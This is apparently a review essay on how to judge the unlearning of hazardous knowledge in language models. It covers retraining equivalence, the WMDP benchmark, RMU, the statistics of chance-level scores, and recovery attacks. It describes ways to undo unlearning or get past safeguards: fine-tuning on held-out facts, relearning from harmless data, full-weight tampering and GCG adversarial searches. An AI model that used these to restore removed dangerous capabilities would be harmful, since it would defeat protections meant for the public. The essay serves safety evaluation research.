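# Targets for unlearning hazardous knowledge other than equivalence to retraining

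## What does retraining equivalence ask for, and why seek another target?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of some training data from a trained machine-learning model. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the early work to the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company may already have trained a model on the data before a request arrives. Deleting the record from a database doesn't change the model, and discarding the model also loses what it learned from everyone else's data.

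Large language models gave unlearning a second use. These models train on enormous collections of web pages, books and scientific papers, and may pick up knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers have proposed using unlearning to remove it. They adopted the earlier methods along with their standard of success, which is that the unlearned model should match one that never trained on the deleted data. That standard suits a request to erase one person's records, but it is a poor fit for hazardous knowledge.

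### The definition

D is the training data. The forget set, S, is the part of D whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the retain set, D∖S, is the rest. If A is the training procedure, then A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is the model the developer would get by starting again without the forget set. An unlearning algorithm, U, adjusts the original model and should produce the same result as retraining, using far less computation.

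Training involves chance, so "the same place" needs a careful definition. Two runs on identical data end with different weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) if they start from different random values or use the examples in a different order. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning in terms of probability distributions. The distribution of weights that unlearning produces must equal the distribution that retraining produces. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

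Hardly anyone can reach exact equality with a large model, so theorists allow some slack. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a version from Neel and colleagues that takes its form from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. An algorithm U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models, two inequalities hold:

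Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr stands for probability over the random choices in training and unlearning. R can be any collection of models, such as all models with a property an auditor might look for. ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and δ (delta) adds a small fixed allowance. If both are zero, the two probabilities must be equal. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, if 20% of retrained models have the auditor's property, then between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models must have it.

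Because the inequalities run in both directions, an unlearned model fails if it has either less or more knowledge than the retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) openly accept the consequence in *Position* that unlearning should not remove any capability the retrained model has.

### How a hazard survives perfect unlearning

Suppose a model was trained on 11,000 virology papers, and its developer puts 1,000 of them in the forget set. The other 10,000 cover much the same viruses and the same laboratory methods, so a model retrained without the 1,000 would have nearly as much knowledge of virology as the original. A perfect unlearning algorithm would reproduce that retrained model. The developer would then have met the standard of retraining equivalence, even though a malicious user could still get nearly as much help from the model as before.

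Triantafillou and colleagues make this point precise using Feldman's memorisation score. For a given training example, the score is the probability that a model predicts the example correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability when that example is left out. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high, since no model would guess the label without having seen it. A paper that restates common virology scores close to zero. If models answer a question about a virus correctly 90% of the time when trained with the paper and 88% without it, retraining equivalence requires removing only those two percentage points. Triantafillou and colleagues note that when the whole forget set consists of examples like this, the right course under the classic definition is to leave the model unchanged.

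An exception matters for some hazards. If only one document contains a dangerous protocol, and a model could not work it out from the rest of the training data, deleting that document does remove the protocol.

Bogen and colleagues give a real copyright example of the more common outcome. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so it can stand in for a model retrained without the unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Some of the licensed pictures were personal photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one.

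### Why a longer forget set does not repair it

A complete forget set would need all eleven thousand papers and every textbook chapter, forum post and patent that touches on the subject, and nobody can draw up that list. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or capability may come from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set can leave out documents that contributed to it. Researchers who work on published models often do not control or know the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some of the forget sets in use may contain text the model never trained on.

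Unlearning can fail when the forget set is incomplete. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which algorithms that worked when the forget set contained every corrupted example failed catastrophically when it contained only some of them.

With a long list, by contrast, a developer risks deleting too much. Bogen and colleagues observe that to stop a model from drawing Spiderman, one could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form. Doing the same in biology would remove much of what a vaccine researcher needs. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even this might not be enough, because a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless things it still knows. They rank what a developer might want to remove by difficulty.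 Single data points are the easiest because a developer can identify them. Knowledge spread over many documents is harder. The hardest are capabilities that arise from several basic skills together, which no one can trace to particular examples.

Even if a complete list existed, checking an algorithm against the definition would take a retrained model, and a strict check would take many, because the definition compares distributions. No such retrained model exists for a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its day). Bogen and colleagues describe the cost of retraining, which researchers often call the "gold standard", as often prohibitive at this scale, because the developer has to discard all the earlier training and begin again. Some procedures give the same guarantee with less computation, but the developer has to organise training around later deletion from the start.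 Nobody can apply them to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained without them.

Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition can be right even when it is hard to test. When retraining is impractical, they suggest using a stated substitute, which can be a model with only the fine-tuning stage (the shorter, later training that adapts a finished model) redone, a small-scale retraining study, or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. These substitutes work well for data added late in training and all at once. TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, compares unlearned models with a retrained one in this way. But virology is scattered throughout the general text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, so there is usually no saved copy from before the model was trained on it. That leaves the small-scale study, and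 researchers then have to argue that its result applies to a model many times larger.

### The order of training changes the result

Retraining equivalence also rests on the assumption that a model's behavior depends only on which data it was trained on. This assumption no longer holds because developers now train in stages, for example on general text first, then instruction-following, then safety. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of these stages affects the result of unlearning.

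Their result concerns "local" algorithms, which update the model using only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the model's error fastest. The simplest local algorithm, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to make the forget-set text less likely. Yu and colleagues also use a looser form of equivalence than the (ε, δ) one. It requires the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions, over a set of test inputs, to stay below a fixed tolerance.

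The proof uses linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down. Take two models that trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so that they end with slightly different weights θ. Let X hold the k inputs of the forget set, y their labels, and η the size of a step. Each step of gradient ascent adds (2η/k)·Xᵀ(Xθ − y) to a model's weights. Subtract one model's update from the other's and the labels cancel, which leaves

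Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k)·XᵀX.

Here Δ₀ is the difference between the two sets of weights before unlearning, Δₜ is the difference after t steps, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I + M stretches every direction that the forget-set inputs span, so the part of the original difference in those directions grows exponentially. Yu and colleagues prove that this part is not zero and that it affects the models' predictions. The two models therefore keep moving apart and cannot both stay close to the same retrained model.

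The theorem alone is a weaker objection to retraining equivalence than it sounds. Gradient ascent on a squared error has no natural stopping point, and if it runs long enough it ruins a model regardless of the order of training. In practice people stop early, so the experiments, which cover the first few steps, are stronger evidence.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, the TOFU author profiles, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusals in the training order, from first to last. As a test case, they then made the models unlearn the refusals using gradient ascent and two related methods, NPO and SimNPO. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of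 a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics also differed by more than 20 percentage points from one order to another.

Forgetting was usually slowest when it came right after learning. This holds for 13 of the 15 pairings of model and algorithm in the published scores, although Yu and colleagues count only one exception.

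Yu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that is more directly relevant to hazards. For each of 40 unsafe prompts, they taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two differently worded harmful answers and one refusal, in six different orders. They then applied unlearning to one of the harmful answers. The other harmful answer also faded under two of the orders but survived under the other four. A developer who ran the same algorithm on the same data could therefore remove a harmful answer or only one phrasing of it, depending on a training history the developer may not know.

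Yu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can have at most two of three properties: locality, independence from training history, and retraining equivalence. Their argument does not cover algorithms that also use the retain set, such as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a leading method for hazardous knowledge that disturbs a model's internal activations on hazardous text and preserves them on other text. A defender of retraining equivalence could also give each model its own reference, retrained through the same stages in the same order. Some divergence would then be legitimate, but the experiments cannot show how much because they include no comparison with retrained models. The result counts strongly against the algorithms that need the least computation and against the idea that each dataset has a single correct answer, but it does not show that every method must fail.

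### Two proposals for the word "unlearning"

Some researchers have concluded that one word is covering two different problems. They disagree about which problem should keep it.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, with retraining as the reference. For other methods they prefer names such as suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). On their account, WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, measures capability suppression. They argue that removing a hazard starts from a policy decision that no training set can settle, such as whether a model that has "forgotten" bomb-making should withhold only the assembly steps or the relevant chemistry as well. Their definition would give claims of unlearning a fixed meaning.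 A developer who reports unlearning would have to give the public a comparison with a retrained model or a stated substitute, and could not count a model that merely refuses to answer.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse. They argue that training reduces error on a finite set of examples, while learning extends to new examples of the same kind. They would therefore call undoing the effect of particular examples "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, with the reference being a model that never trained on any instance of it. This definition keeps hazard removal tied to what a model has learned, whereas Yoon and colleagues leave it to policy. The distinction also helps researchers choose the right tests. A membership inference attack, which is used to detect whether a particular document was in the training data, is a sensible check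 on untraining, but a model could pass it for every paper in the forget set and still retain knowledge of virology.

Both groups agree that a model retrained without the forget set is the wrong standard for hazards, but they disagree about whether a hazard corresponds to a definite body of training examples. The definition that Triantafillou and colleagues propose requires such a body, and they concede that it does not cover very general abilities, which have none. The scale of difficulty that Barez and colleagues describe suggests that the definition does not cover some dangerous capabilities either, and for those Yoon and colleagues have the better case. For a field of knowledge with a recognisable literature, such as virology, the reference that Triantafillou and colleagues propose at least makes sense, even if nobody can construct it perfectly. Papers on hazardous knowledge mostly still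 use "unlearning" for both kinds of case.

### Suppression, removal and what the attacker can reach

An intervention can suppress knowledge, so that it stays in the weights but the model does not express it, or remove it, so that the model would have to learn it again. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by which of the two their designers intend, and place gradient ascent under removal and RMU under suppression. Yoon and colleagues list gradient ascent as suppression, reasoning that it only moves probability away from chosen outputs. The designer's intention evidently does not determine which effect a method has, and Ren and colleagues themselves discuss findings that many removal methods behave like suppression. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) similarly cites work in which targeted retraining often brought unlearned knowledge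 back, and *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this weakness to "spurious suppressors" that form while the knowledge itself stays in place.

Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppressing outputs. Whether they are right depends on what access the attacker has to the model.

An attacker who can only prompt the model reaches it through a chat window or an API, where the developer can filter both the prompts and the model's responses. Suppression may be enough here if it holds up when the attacker rephrases the question. It protects less against an attacker who pastes the missing facts into the prompt and lets the model reason from them. Shumailov and colleagues named this problem "ununlearning", and removal does not solve it either.

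Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model further on them, and the customer uses the result without seeing the weights. The developer can inspect the examples, but Barez and colleagues report that unlearned knowledge has come back after fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless, unrelated data, which an inspector would have little reason to reject.

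An attacker who has the full weights, because the developer published them or somebody stole them, can train the model on anything, alter its internal activations, discard every filter and keep trying in private. An attacker with enough skill and computing power can therefore restore knowledge that the developer has only suppressed.

The (ε, δ) definition contains no attacker, no measure of danger and no cost. Researchers and developers have used or proposed five other targets that bring in at least one of these:

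- A chance-level score means that the model does no better than random guessing (25% with four options) on a test of hazardous knowledge.
- Parity with a never-exposed model means that the model can do no more in the hazardous domain than one that trained without any text on it.
- A high relearning cost means that an attacker with a fine-tuning service or the weights needs a great deal of data, computation or money to bring the capability back.
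- Tamper resistance means that an attacker who changes the weights or activations within a stated budget gains little hazardous capability.
- Staying below a capability threshold means that the model, even after a determined effort to draw out everything it can do, remains short of the level at which its developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

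## What does a chance-level score on a hazard test measure?

A chance-level score is the easiest of the five targets to check, because the test requires only the unlearned model and a list of questions with known answers. The list is usually WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with the unlearning method RMU. The paper's RMU results set the pattern for later work, which aims to lower the hazard score towards the chance level of 25% while keeping scores on everything else unchanged.

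### A public test of dangerous knowledge

Before WMDP, AI companies and governments mostly tested models for dangerous knowledge in private and on a few specific routes to harm. Outside researchers had no common measure of whether unlearning worked. But a public list of questions and answers about making weapons would help someone make them.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as expert-level virology and software reverse engineering. WMDP leaves out instructions for producing a weapon. It also leaves out general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which is harmless and which unlearning should leave intact.

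A subject qualifies if it is a precursor to something more dangerous, closely related to it, or a component of it. Research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. In chemistry, questions about synthesis or buying materials vary widely in hazard, so the writers collected ones near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. A cyberweapon has components such as a payload and a trigger, and the writers concentrated on components with mainly offensive uses. They reasoned that a method that removes this knowledge should also remove much of the more dangerous knowledge.

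Academics and technical consultants chose the subjects by writing a threat model for each field, which sets out the stages an attacker has to go through. In biology, the attacker conceives, designs, builds and tests a threat, learns from the results and eventually releases it. In a cyberattack, the attacker gathers information about the target, finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it and then keeps control of the machine. For chemical weapons, the stages are obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, covert transport and deployment.

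At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further experts judged the sensitivity of each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers helped the team check the whole set against American export controls. The work cost more than $200,000 and produced 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack unevenly, with more than 1,200 on finding vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons and only 20 on reconnaissance.

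The review also set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge of the same kind, though a multiple-choice score doesn't directly measure how much a model could help an attacker.

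Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help. The chance-level target depends on this claim. They also say that a model with a high score may still be safe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

### How RMU lowers the score

RMU briefly fine-tunes a model to change its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. It needs a forget set of hazardous text, a retain set of harmless text and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

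Before training starts, the developer draws a random direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length one, and keeps it fixed. The developer also picks one layer of the model, usually an early one. Training then reduces the sum of two losses, both measured at that layer:

L_forget = average over tokens t of hazardous text of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over tokens t of harmless text of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

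L = L_forget + α·L_retain

M_new(t) is the activation in the model under training at token t (a word or piece of a word), and M_old(t) is the activation in the frozen copy. The forget loss falls as activations on hazardous text approach c·u, a large vector unrelated to the text. The retain loss falls as activations on harmless text approach their original values. The constant c sets the size of the disturbance, and α sets the weight given to harmless text. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used the seventh layer, with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and changed the weights of only that layer and the two before it.

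An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Experiments showed that the direction made no difference and that the gain came from making the activations larger, so Li and colleagues switched to a random direction. They attribute the gain to oversized activations being hard for the later layers to process.

The biology forget set consisted of the research papers that the writers had drawn the WMDP questions from, and the cybersecurity set came from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. RMU never trained on the questions themselves. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

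They tested RMU on three open models and used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, to check that the models kept their general knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
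| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

In 2024 this was a large advance. The best of three earlier methods lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8%, and it wrecked the model's ability to hold a conversation, which RMU mostly preserved. RMU changed Zephyr's MMLU average only slightly, but it lowered the scores in some neighbouring subjects much more. Virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and computer security from 65% to 45%, while college biology lost only about five points.

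### Close to 25% and equal to 25%

Li and colleagues describe the scores of Zephyr and Yi after unlearning as near random. Whether a score is statistically at chance depends on the number of questions. If a model guesses on n questions, the standard error, which is the typical distance between its score and 25%, is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). This is about 1.2 percentage points for the biology questions, 1.0 for cybersecurity and 2.1 for chemistry. All six scores after unlearning in the table are at least three standard errors above 25%, so guessing is not a plausible explanation for any of them.

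A simple formula converts the remaining gap into a number of questions. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, or 0.25 + 0.75k. By this formula, the share of biology questions Zephyr could answer without guessing fell from about 52% to about 8% (roughly 105 questions). These figures are rough because the formula ignores partial knowledge and any clues in the options.

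If a later method does better and its score is statistically indistinguishable from 25%, that is still a weaker result than showing that the score is equivalent to 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a shortened biology test of 868 questions. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so on an ordinary significance test, scores between about 22.1% and 27.9% do not differ significantly from chance. This range widens as the test gets shorter, so a developer could reach "no significant difference from chance" just by asking fewer questions. With 100 questions, a score of 33% would qualify.

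To show equivalence to chance, the developer has to choose a margin in advance and then demonstrate that the true score lies within it. A margin of 3 points, for example, allows true scores from 22% to 28%. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. The observed score passes only if it is at least 1.645 standard errors (1.645 × 1.47 ≈ 2.4 points) inside both limits. It must therefore fall between roughly 24.4% and 25.6%, or between 212 and 222 correct answers out of 868. A model that scored 27% would fail this test, even though its score would not differ significantly from chance.

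A model that was guessing would pass the stricter test only about one time in three, because the window for passing is so narrow. Raising that to four times in five would take about 1,800 questions, which is more than the whole biology set.

Statistics cannot determine the margin either. By the formula above, a true score of 28% corresponds to knowing 4% of the answers, or about 51 of the 1,273 biology questions. It matters which 51 they are. They could all be in the category of 135 questions on ways of widening access to pathogens, including ways around the screening of DNA orders. The model would then score about 53% in that category and still only 28% overall. A developer who relies on a chance-level score should report it for each category, although each result will be less certain because it rests on fewer questions.

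### An ignorant model need not score 25%

These calculations assume that a model without the relevant knowledge chooses evenly among the four options, but it may not, because the options can contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. The score a test-taker can reach from such clues, without knowing the subject, is the test's knowledge-free baseline. For these questions, it is at least 21 points above chance.

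O'Brien and colleagues tested how well three models could pick the correct answer from the four options without seeing the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 70B probably did not get its score by memorising the benchmark, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

Some of this success comes from knowledge of biology rather than guesses based on style. One question is about an enzyme's role in influenza virus replication. The correct option is the longest of the four and the only one that accurately describes how influenza copies itself, so a model with some knowledge of biology could recognise it without seeing the question. The options-only scores therefore reflect both test-taking tricks and knowledge, and probably overstate what a model could score without that knowledge. The 46%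 from choosing the longest answer doesn't have this problem, because that strategy requires no biology.

In one of two repairs to the test, O'Brien and colleagues deleted the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions. The remaining 868 questions form what O'Brien and colleagues call the robust subset.

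The deletion removes many but not all of the clues. Each of the three models got all 405 deleted questions right, so their scores on the remaining 868 can be calculated. Llama 3.3 got about 291 of these right (33.5%) without seeing the questions, and the other two got about 29% and 27%. For a model that is good at using such clues, 25% may still be too low a baseline on the repaired test.

The other repair removes the list of options. In this cloze (fill-in-the-blank) version, the researcher presents the question with each of the four candidate answers separately. For each answer, the researcher records the log-probability the model assigns to its words, averaged over its length so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The candidate with the highest average counts as the model's choice. Some questions, such as those with "both A and C" among the options, make no sense in this form.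 Removing 197 of them left 1,076.

A model taking the cloze test cannot compare the options or detect that one is longer than the others. The test is also harder for a model that has learned the subject, because the model may still assign a low probability to the answer's particular wording. Clues in the options therefore affect cloze scores less, but a model can score at chance on the cloze test even when it has knowledge that a multiple-choice test would detect.

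O'Brien and colleagues also trained models from scratch on data from which they had filtered text on hazardous biology. These models' scores indicate how a relatively ignorant model performs on each version of the test. They scored 40–41% on the full multiple-choice test and 34–35% on the robust subset, compared with 53% and 43% for a model trained on unfiltered data. On the cloze test they scored at about chance. Their multiple-choice scores may partly reflect knowledge that slipped through the filter. Even so, a developer who requires a score of 25% on the full test is setting a much lower target than these models reached with most of the relevant text removed from their training data.

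Scores can also rise when a model has learned nothing true. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology papers, expecting the hazard score to fall, but it often rose. They suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the field's vocabulary and so helped them exploit clues in the test.

### Scores below chance

A model with no information about the answers cannot reliably avoid the correct ones. If a model scores far below 25% on a long test, something is making it avoid the correct answers, possibly knowledge of which ones are correct. A model that scores 0% must be able to identify the correct answer every time.

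*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless counts lower scores as better forgetting, even below the 25% expected from guessing. Its method finds neurons that are active when a model makes unsupported claims, and weakens them. The method was tested on school and university subjects from MMLU, which the WMDP paper had proposed as harmless practice targets for unlearning. Zephyr's scores fell to 14.6% in physics, 15.3% in law and 14.2% in economics, compared with between 27% and 28% in all three after RMU. The paper describes its results as the strongest forgetting.

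Even on a 400-question test, 14.2% would be five standard errors below chance. Suppose the model could still answer a share k of the questions correctly, but always chose a wrong option on those and picked at random on the rest. Its expected score would be 0.25 × (1 − k), so a score of 14.2% would mean it could still answer about 43% of the economics questions. RMU's 27.3% looks worse in their ranking but is closer to the 25% expected from a model with no knowledge of economics.

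Retained knowledge is only one possible explanation for a score below chance. A model that avoids the longest option would also score below chance on a test where the longest option is often correct. On the WMDP biology questions, choosing at random among the other three options would score 18%. A model that always gives the same letter can also fall below 25%, if that letter is correct less often than the others. A researcher can check for both patterns by counting the letters and answer lengths the model chooses. If neither pattern accounts for the low score, retained knowledge becomes the more likely explanation. Either way, a score of 14% should prompt an investigation, and a ranking that rewards it gives developers a reason to train models to answer wrongly.

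### Lost facts or lost test-taking

Lowering a model's score to exactly 25% may damage its ability to take the test without removing the facts. The standard scoring procedure would not reveal this, because it counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token as the model's answer. This produces an answer to every question, even if the model would write nonsense in a free response.

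RMU makes this kind of damage likely. A question about virology is text on a hazardous subject, so the oversized activations can appear while the model processes the question. The later layers may then be unable to compare the options, even if the weights still hold the relevant facts. Zephyr's score of 31.2% after RMU fits this account. It is about 15 points below the score for always choosing the longest answer, and about 9 points below the filtered models' score on the same questions. The second comparison is rough because those models differ from Zephyr in size and training.

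Another sign comes from an attack that Li and colleagues made on Yi-34B using GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model answer a question it would normally refuse. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps. After RMU, the model was still producing gibberish at 2,500 steps, which they took as a sign of robustness. They tried only two prompts, and the added strings were themselves gibberish. Still, the unlearned model didn't produce even a coherent wrong answer, which a person who knows no virology can write.

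The clearest evidence concerns circuit breaking, a related method that pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. O'Brien and colleagues wrote an open-book test of 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, as expected of models that only lack the facts. Models with circuit breaking did badly, so their low scores on ordinary hazard tests must be due at least partly to a failure to process text on the subject.

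Such a failure may be enough to stop an attacker who can only type questions. But it is a problem for a vaccine researcher who pastes in a paper and asks for a summary, and it makes the score weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Researchers can test whether a low score reflects missing knowledge or poor test-taking. To check whether their filtered models were simply unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained one of them on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened to exclude hazardous biology. Its score on the robust subset rose only from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered model gained about as much. Poor test-taking therefore explains little of the gap between the two models' scores. The same check is harder to interpret for an unlearned model, because even training on harmless text can bring suppressed knowledge back. A safer check is to show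 the model the answer options without the question, before and after unlearning. If it could use clues in the options before unlearning but no longer can, part of the fall in its hazard score comes from lost test-taking ability.

### The target in 2026

Few of these cautions have changed how researchers compare new methods. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) report that their method lowers Zephyr's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score falls only from 58.90% to 58.05%. They present this as an improvement over RMU, for which they report scores of 28.20% and 57.50%.

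Their result is excellent by the field's usual standards. It is within about 1.5 standard errors of 25%, so it is not significantly different from chance. However, it narrowly fails an equivalence test with a 3-point margin, which would require a score no higher than about 26.4%.

The method does not change the model's weights. The developer sorts the forget set into topics and stores an average activation for each one. When a prompt arrives, a small separate model compares it with the stored topics. If the prompt is similar enough to any of them, the software rotates the main model's activations away from the direction associated with that topic. Other prompts go through unaltered. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the method is for models whose weights stay private, that the hazardous content remains in the weights, and that deleting the stored activations brings back the original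 model.

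## Does a chance-level score show that the knowledge is gone?

A model can score at chance on WMDP because unlearning removed the hazardous facts or because it only suppressed them. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, methods that edit a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows. Researchers have checked that assumption by trying to recover the facts without reteaching them.

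### Testing on facts the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

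where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original set of weights and U(θ) is the set after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, so learning some does not help with the rest. For example, one dataset pairs twentieth-century events with their years, and knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help date the release of Pac-Man. They apply unlearning to all the facts, fine-tune the unlearned model on some of them (T), and test it on the rest (V).

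If the model answers the questions in V after fine-tuning on T, the answers must have come from its weights, because T does not contain them. Unlearning treated both parts alike, so if it only taught the model to avoid answering questions of this kind, training on T can reverse the habit and bring back the answers to V too. In a post on the same work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger explains that fine-tuning should make the model try to answer, but a model without the facts would still fail.

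The argument fails if T contains any information about V. To check for this, Deeb and Roger used a dataset of invented names with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen these birth years and fine-tuned it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%. Part of the excess over the 25% expected by chance probably arises because they report the best score on V across several learning rates and training lengths. This inflates all their scores a little, but by much less than the recoveries they report.

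### How much came back

The main experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference and random incorrect answer. Gradient difference runs gradient ascent on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. Random incorrect answer trains the model on false versions of each fact. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They applied unlearning to facts written as ordinary sentences, then fine-tuned and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, 628 in T and 157 in V.

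Deeb and Roger measure the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, the rate was above 88% with all three methods on the historical events, MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 52.8%, which is a recovery rate of 88%. If we correct both scores for guessing, the rate falls to about 79%, which still means that most of the knowledge survived.

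Deeb and Roger also attacked the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had published after applying RMU, and recovered most of its lost accuracy on WMDP. The scores of around 30% that RMU became known for therefore came from a model that still stored much of the knowledge that seemed to be gone. On the historical events, fine-tuning on T still brought back a high score on V even after Deeb and Roger had increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%.

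The birthdays gave a different result. The people were invented, so Llama had to learn their birthdays in an extra round of fine-tuning. With gradient difference and random incorrect answer, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model remembered nearly every birthday, that rate corresponds to about the same accuracy as the model that had never seen them. Roger concludes in a post that unlearning apparently did remove this information. With RMU, the recovery rate was still high. An early draft of the paper reported recovery with the other two methods as well, but some names in its dataset appeared twice with different birthdays, and the result changed once Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake.

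This exception makes the main result more convincing, since it shows that the test doesn't find hidden knowledge in every case. It also casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, which use invented facts that a model has to learn by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They have only one dataset of this kind, but they advise researchers to test unlearning on facts from pretraining, which is where a model would learn most of its virology.

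To test whether their attack could miss hidden facts, the researchers built a model that they knew still contained such facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, leaving the first half unchanged. The score on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while the model still scored 82% on other birthdays it was meant to keep. The attack, which fine-tunes the model on some of the unlearned birthdays, raised the score on the rest to 83%.

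A high recovery rate is good evidence that the facts were still there, but a low one doesn't prove that they are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts might not uncover the others. Their test also needs facts that don't overlap, so they cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to 785. A skill such as writing code can't be split into independent facts, so the test cannot cover the general capabilities that Barez and colleagues consider the hardest to remove.

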